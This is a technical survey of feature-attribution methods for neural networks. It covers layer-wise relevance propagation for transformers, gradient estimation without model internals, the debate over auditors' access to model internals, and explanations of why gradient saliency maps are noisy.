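R(a) = R(b) = 0.5 · R(c)

Arras and colleagues get this split by detaching half of the product:

ĉ = 0.5 · (a · b) + [0.5 · (a · b)], with the bracket detached

The two halves still add up to a · b, but only the first passes a gradient back. Factor a now receives a gradient of 0.5 · b · g, and multiplying that by a gives 0.5 · R(c). With a = 3, b = 4 and g = 1, the product's relevance R(c) is 12. Plain gradient × input assigns 12 to each factor, while the modified version assigns 6 to each. An earlier rule from Ali and colleagues (2022) treats the attention weight as a constant by detaching it, which assigns all 12 to the value vector.

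Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, such as its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output practically unchanged. If f(kx) = f(x) for every positive k, then differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

The gradient × input scores therefore cancel out, whatever the size of the output. Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear, and AttnLRP keeps this approach. Implementing it again requires detaching only one value.

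Softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it already equals gradient × input, as Arras and colleagues prove. The rule does not preserve total relevance, but they consider this justified because softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output acts like a bias.

To compute AttnLRP for a typical language model, a user edits the activation functions, the products and the normalisation layers, but not the linear layers. Image networks can require more editing, because other LRP rules often suit their convolutional layers better. Arras and colleagues show that one of these rules, which distributes relevance only among positive contributions, also fits the gradient form, but it requires changing the convolutional layers themselves.

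### How much faster the gradient form is

Arras and colleagues compared their software, LRPx, with the version of LXT available in February 2025. That version of LXT replaced the backward function of every layer and computed the relevance explicitly. They timed AttnLRP on 1,000 sentences with two types of graphics processor. At the median, LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base (110 million parameters) and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion).

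Both programs run one forward and one backward pass, so the gain comes from removing extra operations within the passes. The gain was smaller on the larger model, and these timings don't show how large it would be at 70 billion parameters. LXT's developers have since adopted the approach, which they credit to Arras and colleagues. LRP still needs the same access to the model, because the user has to edit its code. But the edited model gives the same outputs as the original, so one copy can produce both the predictions and the maps.

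### Keeping the rules up to date

Input gradients work on any differentiable network without extra programming, but LRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, and new types keep appearing. In 2019, two years after the transformer was introduced, Alber still described attention layers as a challenge for most propagation-based methods. According to Achtibat and colleagues, earlier attempts to apply LRP to transformers reused standard rules that did not fit softmax, products or normalisation, and the results were numerically unstable or unfaithful. Arras and colleagues date the first implementation for a complete transformer to 2023. Earlier versions skipped the blocks between the attention layers.

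The software may not raise an error when a layer has no propagation rule. TorchRay, for example, uses the ordinary gradient step for layers it does not recognise, which its documentation warns may be inappropriate. The resulting map mixes two methods. Even with a rule for every layer, the map can depend on how the programmer divides the network into layers.

ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, also has to be adapted to different architectures, although it doesn't use a backward pass. It divides a language model's logit among the tokens in two forward passes. The first is a standard pass that records the activations, and the second is a specially designed pass that combines them with the weights. The published version covered models that predict the next token and normalise activations before each block. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama models by adding support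 for a different kind of normalisation and for attention heads that share some of their computations. Their comparison has no ALTI-Logit results for BERT, which normalises after each block and fills in missing words, because adapting the method to it would have required a substantial redesign.

Even when every layer has a rule, users still have to choose which rule to use. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used LRP on models that classify cells from their gene activity. They compared AttnLRP's rules with the older approach of treating attention weights as constants. For each relevance map, they masked genes from least to most relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means that the map better separated the genes that affected the model's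 output from those that did not.

| Model | Attention weights constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence, based on Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| Cell2Sentence, based on Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| scGPT | 4.948 | 5.140 |

The older rule was about 15 per cent better on the Gemma-based model, and AttnLRP was 7 and 4 per cent better on the other two. The scores have no error ranges, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. In a separate model that predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, switching rules in one component barely changed the ranking of genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing the scores. How much the choice of rule matters depends on the model, and finding out requires a test like this one, with many forward passes. Arras and colleagues also found that the most accurate method differed between model families.

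### DynamicLRP

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove most of the programming. They point out that LXT needs a patched copy of each model it supports. Their system, DynamicLRP, works on the computation graph instead. This is the record of individual operations that a framework such as PyTorch makes during the forward pass to compute gradients later. New architectures often introduce new layers, but these consist mostly of the same additions, multiplications and rearrangements of data. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 such operations.

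The main difficulty is that the graph stores only what a gradient needs. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch does not keep a or b. LRP needs these values to split the relevance between them, which Lee and Millan Arias propose doing in proportion to their absolute values. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a "promise", which postpones the split, and continues through the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recalculate the missing one. It then makes the split and sends the relevance along the path it has already followed. Additions are common in transformers because each block adds its result to its input. These skip connections can leave two branches waiting for each other, in which case DynamicLRP searches ahead of the normal order.

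DynamicLRP reads the model's computation graph without changing the model, so LRP no longer requires the ability to edit the computation, only to read activations and weights. Across 15 architectures for text, images, audio and other data, its rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92 per cent. Of the 25 missing operations, 24 were in one model, Mamba-130m.

Coverage means only that a rule exists, and the resulting map may still be unfaithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four models, the largest with 780 million parameters. On the two image models, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in one case and slightly outperformed Zennit, an established LRP library, in the other. DynamicLRP removes much of the model-specific code, but someone still has to choose the rules for each model. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set separate parameters for convolutional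 and linear layers and sent no relevance through the softmax.

It also uses more memory than the specialised software:

| Model | Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Gradient × input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG16, a convolutional network | Plain gradient | 156.83 | 0.89 GB |
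| | LRP in Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP on the vision transformer and slower than Zennit on VGG16, and it used about 65 per cent more memory in both cases. Lee and Millan Arias think it used more memory on the vision transformer because it stores the full computation graph, while AttnLRP's software stores only parts of it. The high figure for gradient × input suggests that the programs differed in more than the attribution method.

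All three LRP programs also took 5 to 10 times as long as computing a gradient. Judging by the number of passes, LRP should take about as long as a gradient, so most of this gap must come from the software. A user who chooses LRP for its speed should time the program they plan to use.

### Models that run without gradients

Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run a backward pass. Software for serving language models to many users, such as vLLM, normally runs only forward passes. It records no computation graph, does not keep the activations that a backward pass needs, and often relies on fast routines that have no backward version. Some serving software also rounds activations to a coarse number format, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

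If the serving software doesn't support backward passes, even the model's owner can't run gradients, LRP or DynamicLRP on it. To get an attribution map, the owner has to load the weights into a framework that does support them and find the extra memory. That framework's arithmetic may also differ slightly from the serving software's, so the map may be for a slightly different output from the one the user received. Occlusion and leave-one-out can run on the serving software, as long as it reports the probability of a given output.

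## What can be done without access to the model's internals?

A user who can only send inputs and read scores can still estimate a gradient, but the number of queries grows with the number of values in each input and exceeds 100,000 for a photograph. Most users therefore score larger pieces of the input or compute attributions on a different model whose internals they can access.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

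The direct way is finite differences. The user raises one input by a small amount h, queries the model again and divides the change in output by h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h

where eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 for all the others. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. With one query for the original image, the map takes 150,529 queries, while a backward pass gives the same numbers for the price of about two. At a tenth of a cent per query, one map would cost 150 dollars. It might also be useless. If the interface rounds probabilities to four decimal places, a small change to one colour value of one pixel will usually make no visible difference, and the estimate will be zero.

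Spending a whole query on one pixel looks wasteful, so an obvious alternative is to change all the inputs at once. Let u be a random direction whose n components are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Two queries, f(x) and f(x + hu), give the slope of the output in that direction, which is u·∇f. Multiplying the slope by u turns it into an estimate of the whole gradient:

ĝ = u (u·∇f)

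The estimate is right on average. The mean of uᵢuⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the mean of ĝᵢ is ∂f/∂xᵢ. A single estimate, however, is far off. The normal distribution looks the same from every angle, so we can rotate the axes until the gradient lies along the first one. Then u·∇f = u₁‖∇f‖, and the squared length of the estimate is

‖ĝ‖² = u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ‖∇f‖²

The mean of u₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other n − 1 products has mean 1, so the mean squared length is (n + 2)‖∇f‖². Since the estimate is right on average, its expected squared error is that number minus ‖∇f‖²:

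E‖ĝ − ∇f‖² = (n + 1)‖∇f‖²

Averaging over m independent directions divides the expected squared error by m. For the photograph, this error falls to ‖∇f‖² only after 150,529 directions. An all-zero map has the same error and needs no queries. By that point, finite differences would have produced a nearly exact gradient. The one advantage of random directions is that the user can stop early and still have an estimate, though a poor one.

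### The likelihood-ratio method

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, try to improve on this with a technique from the training of networks without backpropagation. They add normal noise zₖ with standard deviation σ to m copies of the image, query the model on each copy, and weight each noise pattern by the score it produced:

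ĝ = (1/mσ²) · Σₖ f(x + zₖ) · zₖ

The sum gives more weight to noise patterns that produce high scores, so it leans towards changes that raise the score. On average it equals the mean gradient over the noisy copies, so the method in effect estimates a SmoothGrad map using only forward passes.

It does not escape the dependence on n. Adding up the variance that Zhang and colleagues derive for each input gives, for small σ,

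[(n + 1)‖∇f‖² + n · f(x)² / σ²] / m

The first term is again the error from using random directions. The second arises because the formula uses the raw score f(x + zₖ) instead of its difference from f(x). For example, let f = 10 + x be a function of one input, with x = 0 and σ = 0.1. The true derivative is 1, but an estimate from a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 100. Subtracting f(0) = 10 from the score reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4 and requires only one extra query for the whole map. A larger σ also shrinks the second term, but the average is then the gradient of a more heavily smoothed model.

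The cosine similarity between two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a model that is linear around the image, the first term alone would give a similarity of about 1/√(1 + (n + 1)/m). The table compares this value with the similarities that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Noisy copies | Measured similarity to the true gradient | Similarity from the first term alone |
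|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 11.4% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 63% |

The two columns agree up to 1,000 copies, except at 10 copies, where the measured value is oddly high. Beyond 1,000, the measured similarity is well below the value in the other column. The second variance term may account for part of the gap. Smoothing may account for more, because the noise had a variance of 1.0 and adding copies does not remove the difference between a smoothed gradient and the true one.

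To reduce the variance, Zhang and colleagues add noise to one randomly placed block of the image at a time. Similarity was 14.8 per cent with blocks half the size of the image and 38.5 per cent with blocks a tenth of its size. Their proof that blocks help assumes that the number of noisy copies for each pixel stays fixed. But a block that covers a tenth of the image reaches each pixel in only a tenth of the queries, so keeping that number fixed takes ten times as many queries. If the total number of queries is fixed, the same formulas show no gain, because the noise each pixel picks up from the other pixels stays the same and the remaining terms grow tenfold.

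The maps nevertheless did well in a common test, which deletes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, or inserts them in that order into a blank image, and tracks the probability of the class. Estimated gradients scored slightly better than exact ones on all four networks and with all four gradient methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. For example, with integrated gradients on the ResNet-18 network, the deletion score improved from 11.9 to 10.3 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 62.2 to 64.8. They credit the smoothing effect of the noise, which is plausible. But a good score on this test isn't evidence that the method recovers the gradient, since maps built from poor estimates of the gradient beat maps built from the gradient itself. The method also needs many queries. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per gradient and 50 steps for integrated gradients. If each step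 needs its own copies, one map takes 50,000 queries, compared with the 8,000 they allowed RISE.

When a model returns only a label or a text, Zhang and colleagues replace the missing score in the formula with a measure of how far the answer is from the correct one. This is either the distance between the two categories in WordNet (a database of word meanings) or the similarity of the two texts according to an open model. They applied this to GPT-Vision, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. When asked about the speed of two cars, the model gave the wrong answer, and the map was concentrated on the car it had wrongly picked. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model could not judge speed from the image. A single map is weak evidence for that, especially since it explains the answer's distance from the correct one rather than the model's confidence.

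### Scoring pieces of a text

None of this applies to a language model behind a commercial interface, because the interface accepts only tokens and users can't add noise to the embeddings.

Without access to the model's internals, the user can only remove or replace pieces of the input, as leave-one-out does. Larger pieces require fewer queries, but the user then can't tell which words within a piece mattered.

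Even this requires a number to compare. Many interfaces return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for a few of the most likely next tokens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, point out that two of these are enough to recover a difference between logits. Softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit when it produces log-probabilities, so the constant cancels:

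log P(yes) − log P(no) = logit(yes) − logit(no)

The difference between the log-probabilities of two answers is called the log-odds. It equals the difference between their logits, so a user can compute it exactly without access to the logits. Suppose a model gives "yes" a log-probability of −0.2 and "no" −1.8, so the log-odds are 1.6. Without the third sentence of the passage, the log-probabilities are −0.9 and −0.6, and the log-odds fall to −0.3. The third sentence's score is the size of that drop, 1.9.

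Newer interfaces often don't provide even log-probabilities. In their June 2026 study, Chlenski and colleagues included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these give end users no log-probabilities. According to them, such interfaces provide at most log-probabilities for a few tokens, so gradients are unavailable.

A user who sees only the model's text can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, provided the interface samples answers at random. If the model says "yes" half the time and the user wants to detect a drop of five percentage points, 800 answers for each version of the prompt are just about enough, since the standard error of the difference is then 2.5 points. Testing twenty sentences takes 21 versions of the prompt, one for each sentence plus the original, and therefore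 16,800 queries, compared with 21 if the interface reports log-probabilities.

### Open models as stand-ins

Another option is to explain an open model and hope that the closed one works in a similar way. Any method will run on the open model because it gives full access. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether an open model's attributions are informative about a closed model, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

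Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time from each of 3,270 prompts, making 27,516 removals, and recorded the change in each model's log-odds. They then compared pairs of models using r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by a linear rescaling of the other's.

| What they compared on BoolQ | Median r² |
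|---|---|
| Predictions, all pairs of models | 0.718 |
| Sentence-removal scores, all pairs | 0.451 |
| Sentence-removal scores, open model with closed model | 0.404 |
| Word-removal scores, all pairs | 0.168 |
| Average attention weights, pairs of open models | 0.904 |
| Attention in an open model with removal scores in any of the models | 0.002 |

Shuffling the scores gave an r² of 0.175, and repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.913, so 0.451 is real agreement but well short of what the measurement allows. Agreement varied widely between pairs of models. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters reached 0.826, while the worst match between an open and a closed model was 0.031. Scores transferred less well when the pieces being scored were finer. This is a problem for gradient maps, which are attractive because they score every token.

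Whether two models agree on an answer is a poor guide to whether they agree on the reasons. Much of the 0.718 agreement on predictions comes from both models getting the same questions right. Among prompts whose correct answer is "true", it falls to 0.498, not far above the 0.428 for removal scores on the same prompts. Chlenski and colleagues also measured how removing a sentence changes the last internal vector before the output. Open models largely agreed on how far the vector moved (r² of 0.843) but not on how its movement lined up with the direction from "no" to "yes" (0.201). So removing a sentence may strongly affect two models but make one more confident and the other less.

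Attention weights barely differ from one open model to another, but the last row of the table shows that they are almost useless for predicting which removals change the answer, in the same model family or any other. Their similarity across models is therefore little reason to carry them over.

Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for chance and 63 per cent for picking a sentence by its word overlap. On the other prompts it was right 47 per cent of the time. Users can identify the favourable third from the open model alone, which makes the result more encouraging for those who can choose their cases. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts.

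Chlenski and colleagues tested removals and attention, but not gradients. A gradient map from a stand-in must describe the stand-in correctly, and the stand-in must also resemble the closed model. Checking that resemblance their way takes log-probabilities from the closed model, and anyone who has those can score its sentences directly with one query each. In that case, a stand-in can still save money on large jobs, after a check on a sample. Stand-ins are most needed for models that return only text, where the resemblance is hardest to check.

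A user can train a small surrogate model instead of using a ready-made open one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this with a model of 181 million parameters, about 71 million of them trainable. The paper treats Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini as closed, although the first two are open. It concedes that testing attributions for free-form text is ill-posed, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

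### The argument about auditors

Auditors who need gradients can't switch to another model, as ordinary customers can, because their task is to examine a particular one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that querying alone leaves too much unexamined. An auditor who can only query a model finds only the failures triggered by the inputs they try. Gradients let the auditor search for failures, because they show which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful output. With weights and activations, the auditor can study more closely how the model reaches its answers. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can bring out abilities it doesn't normally display. Besides querying and access to the model's internals, the paper discusses a third kind of access, to documentation, training data and the results of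 internal tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends querying as a minimum, but not as sufficient. Queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work for any type of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. They also avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible and differ mostly over how often the minimum is enough.

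An auditor without internal access can still test whether a credit model relies on a postcode, or which paragraph led a language model to refuse a request, by removing the postcode or paragraph and directly measuring how the output changes. The case for gradients is stronger when there are thousands of inputs to score, and stronger still for units inside the model, which an outsider can't reach through queries.

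Developers have reasons to refuse white-box access. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that gradient explanations quickly reveal the model, at least for networks far smaller than current language models. The other main worry is trade secrets. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. The report quotes no one on gradients, but it describes how information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

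Casper and colleagues answer that developers can give auditors access without handing over a copy of the model. An auditor can run tests on the developer's own machines, through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on site under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements protect against theft of the weights better than they address the problem Milli and colleagues identified, because the gradients themselves carry information about the model. Limiting how many gradients an auditor can compute or take away would help with that problem.

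### What regulators and embedded evaluators can see

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, for instance when it suspects systemic risks or when the documents it has are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other suitable technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article doesn't mention gradients or weights, but "technical means" is broad enough to cover both. The outcome of a request for a backward pass would therefore probably depend on whether the Commission could justify it for that evaluation.

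In the United States, recent moves toward outside access have been voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. They would get a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

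The first arrangement took shape in October. Six METR employees now have office space, hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA, and the company cannot veto their findings, although it can require narrow redactions. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

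None of these accounts mentions gradients, but the exclusion of architecture still matters. Anthropic could return input gradients through an internal tool without showing how the layers fit together. The rules of LRP, however, depend on the layers, so the evaluators would have to let Anthropic's staff choose the rules, even though they are there to check that staff's work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legally requiring frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. Such a law could specify which computations an evaluator may run, which the phrase "employee-like access" leaves open. An Anthropic employee on a risk team may well be able to compute a gradient, but an evaluator can count on being able to do so only if the agreement grants that access.

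## Why are gradient maps noisy?

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line y = x, yet its slope swings between −9 and 11. Its derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + 10 · cos(1000x)

At x = 1 the slope is about 6.6, and at x = 1.002 it is about −8.9. Gradient × input therefore gives scores of about 6.6 and −8.9, although setting the input to zero lowers the output by about 1 in both cases. Both derivatives are exact and correctly predict the effect of changing x by 0.0001, but they are almost no help in predicting the effect of changing it by 1.

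Differentiation multiplies the height of each wave in a function by the wave's frequency. The ripple here has a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1000, so it contributes up to 10 to the derivative, while the straight line contributes only 1. Any small, rapid variations in a network's output can dominate its gradient in the same way.

Suppose a model applies this f to every pixel and adds up the results. Two neighbouring pixels in a clear sky, with values 1 and 1.002, look identical but get scores of opposite sign, so the ripple shows up as grain in the map. Real networks contain no sine waves, so something else must produce similar variations in them.

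### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues gave an early answer in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), which studied untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network takes one number, passes it through layers of 200 ReLUs and returns one number. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk. Moving the input switches units on or off one at a time, and each switch changes the derivative by one weight, so nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

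By the chain rule, the derivative is a sum over paths through the network, and a path counts only if every unit along it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs turns on half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Of the units that are on for one input, half are then on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with each layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

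(1/2)ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in 16 million for 24.

With skip connections, part of the signal bypasses each layer whichever units are on. This slows the decay in correlation to (3/4)ᴸ, which is still exponential. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, slows it much more. If each layer's contribution is also multiplied by a small constant β, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer network with β = 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7, compared with practically zero without skip connections.

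These results may not fully apply to attribution maps. They describe untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The assumption about shared units fits two unrelated inputs better than two nearly identical photographs, which activate mostly the same units. The correlation is also between gradients at two different inputs, so it is more directly relevant to instability than to the graininess of a single map.

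In trained networks, however, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) found that depth had little effect on fine grain in gradient maps. Skip connections slightly increased it, and batch normalisation generally increased it a lot (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*). Shattering therefore can't be the whole explanation for grainy maps of trained models. These findings don't contradict the 2017 results, because the two studies measured different quantities at different stages of training.

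### Saturation

A network's output often levels off once the evidence for a class is strong, and the gradient then shrinks towards zero. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) note in *Saliency Strikes Back* that this often happens when the explained score is near its maximum, where the model is most certain.

Converting logits to probabilities shrinks the gradient when the model is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The shrinkage alone makes the whole map fainter without changing its pattern, and most software rescales the map for display anyway. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids the problem.

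Saturation inside the network does more damage because it affects some inputs and not others. Take the earlier function with a flat region and add a weak second input:

f(x₁, x₂) = [1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)] + 0.01 · x₂

At the input (2, 1), x₁ contributes 1 of the output's 1.01, but its derivative is again 0, while the derivative for x₂ is 0.01. A heatmap scaled to its highest value therefore shows x₂ as the brightest input and x₁ as black. In a photograph, the decisive pixels can fade in the same way, so weak responses to the background fill the map.

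This explains missing signal better than graininess, since it doesn't explain why the remaining scores vary so much between neighbours. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers had built many attribution methods on the assumption that saturation or abrupt changes in the gradient caused the noise, without rigorously testing either explanation.

### Max-pooling and striding

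In more direct tests, Muzellec and colleagues broke each attribution map down into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad patches, and high frequencies to changes from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency power than maps from occlusion, RISE and other methods that alter the input. Grad-CAM fell in between. The researchers traced the excess to the gradient itself, and then to the network's layers that shrink the image.

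Max-pooling is one way of shrinking it. A typical max-pooling layer divides a grid of activations into blocks of two by two and keeps only the largest value in each block. On the way back, the largest activation receives the block's entire signal and the other three receive nothing. Average-pooling keeps the mean of the four, so it divides the signal equally. If the signal arriving at a block is 4, the two layers return

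| Layer | Signal sent back to the four positions |
|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average-pooling | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Repeated over the whole grid, max-pooling leaves isolated spikes among zeros, which are high frequencies.

Striding means moving a filter more than one position at a time. A filter three positions wide that moves two at a time covers every other position twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, some positions receive signals from four filter placements, some from two and some from one. Even if every placement sends back the same signal, the result is a checkerboard-like pattern.

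To test whether these layers were responsible, Muzellec and colleagues measured the gradient's frequencies at every layer as it passed backwards through ResNet50, a common image network. High-frequency power jumped at the shrinking steps and stayed fairly stable between them. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the jumps don't depend on training. High-frequency power was much lower in a version with average-pooling.

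The main text mentions only the replacement of max-pooling in this last test, but according to the appendix, the test also replaced the strided convolutions. The ResNet50 result therefore can't show how much each of them contributed. VGG16, an older network, gives clearer evidence because it shrinks the image only by max-pooling. Average-pooling reduced the high frequencies there too. Moving the max-pooling windows one position at a time also reduced them, so max-pooling produces more grain when it also shrinks the image. Increasing the step from two to four made little difference.

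### The sharp bends of ReLU

Mehrpanah and colleagues looked at the activation function instead. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network has many such jumps. They occur as a pixel's *value* changes, whereas graininess is variation between *positions* in the image. The paper's main theorem connects the two for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

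The argument treats a trained network as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

Theoretical work on very wide networks supports this approximation. For ReLU networks, the similarity function k closely resembles exp(−|d|), where d is the difference between the two inputs. This function has a sharp peak at d = 0.

Along a row of pixels, the explained image may go from slightly brighter than a training image (d = 0.01) at one pixel to slightly darker (d = −0.01) at the next. The derivative of exp(−|d|) is −0.99 at the first pixel and 0.99 at the second, so the two neighbouring pixels get opposite scores. With a rounded similarity function, such as exp(−d²), the derivatives would be about −0.02 and 0.02, and the map would hardly change between the two pixels.

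Mehrpanah and colleagues then show that rounding off the ReLU makes the network's similarity function smoother, which should make the gradient map less grainy. Their proof considers one training image and assumes that its pixel values cross those of the explained image somewhere. It also relies on the similarity approximation, and they advise caution where this gives counterintuitive results. The theorem is therefore best treated as a prediction to test on real networks.

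For the test, they trained small convolutional networks with SoftPlus, a rounded version of ReLU:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

Here β controls how sharply the function bends, and SoftPlus approaches ReLU as β grows. Its slope rises gradually, from 0.29 at x = −1 to 0.71 at x = 1 when β = 0.9. The networks had no skip connections or batch normalisation, either of which could have obscured the effect of the activation function.

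They measured graininess by "expected frequency", the average spatial frequency in a map, weighted by power. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, expected frequency was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with SoftPlus at β = 0.9. They repeated training from ten random starting points on the other datasets, of small photographs and pictures of clothing, and expected frequency also rose with β.

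To compare networks with similar performance, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set validation accuracy, which was only 60 per cent on Imagenette. When they instead trained until progress stopped, sharper activations still produced more high-frequency power, but the trend was less clear, and the networks with smoother activations ended up less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that the activation function affects graininess, at least in small networks, but the size of the effect in a large, well-trained network is less certain.

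### Why transformers are different

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a vector, and process the vectors with attention layers. They have no max-pooling layers. Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the gradient helped much less on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks, and they suggest that another mechanism may be involved.

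They also describe transformers as having no striding, but the layer that turns patches into vectors is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Because the patches don't overlap, the layer still reads each pixel exactly once, which avoids the uneven coverage that causes checkerboards.

The first layer of a vision transformer can leave a patch-by-patch pattern in gradient maps, because pixels on either side of a patch boundary enter the network through different vectors. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, saw this pattern and attributed it to the non-overlapping patches. Their maps explain how much a training image influenced a prediction, rather than the prediction itself, but the gradient passes through the same first layer. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for vision transformers, links grid-like artefacts both to the patches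 and to how attention routes information.

The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports, from visual inspection rather than measurement, that attribution maps for Swin, a transformer whose attention layers work within small windows, show a fine texture aligned with those windows. The larger square blocks in Swin's Grad-CAM maps come instead from Grad-CAM's coarse 7-by-7 grid. Two other models with the same final grid but no shifted windows show similar blocks.

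The ReLU explanation also fits transformers poorly. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smoother activation function. Expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, although their theory predicts a higher value with ReLU. They suggest that transformers may have a different similarity function from the one the theory assumes. So neither pooling nor the activation function explains the grain in transformers well, and the patches account mainly for the regular grid.

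### Does the noise belong to the model?

Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad, raised the possibility that the seemingly random pixels in grainy maps really are important to the network. Kim and colleagues tried to test this by replacing a 10-by-10-pixel corner of every training image with random values. The corner contained no information about the class, and test accuracy did not change significantly. The trained network's gradient maps still had non-zero values there, and Kim and colleagues took this as evidence that the maps can highlight pixels that are unimportant to the network.

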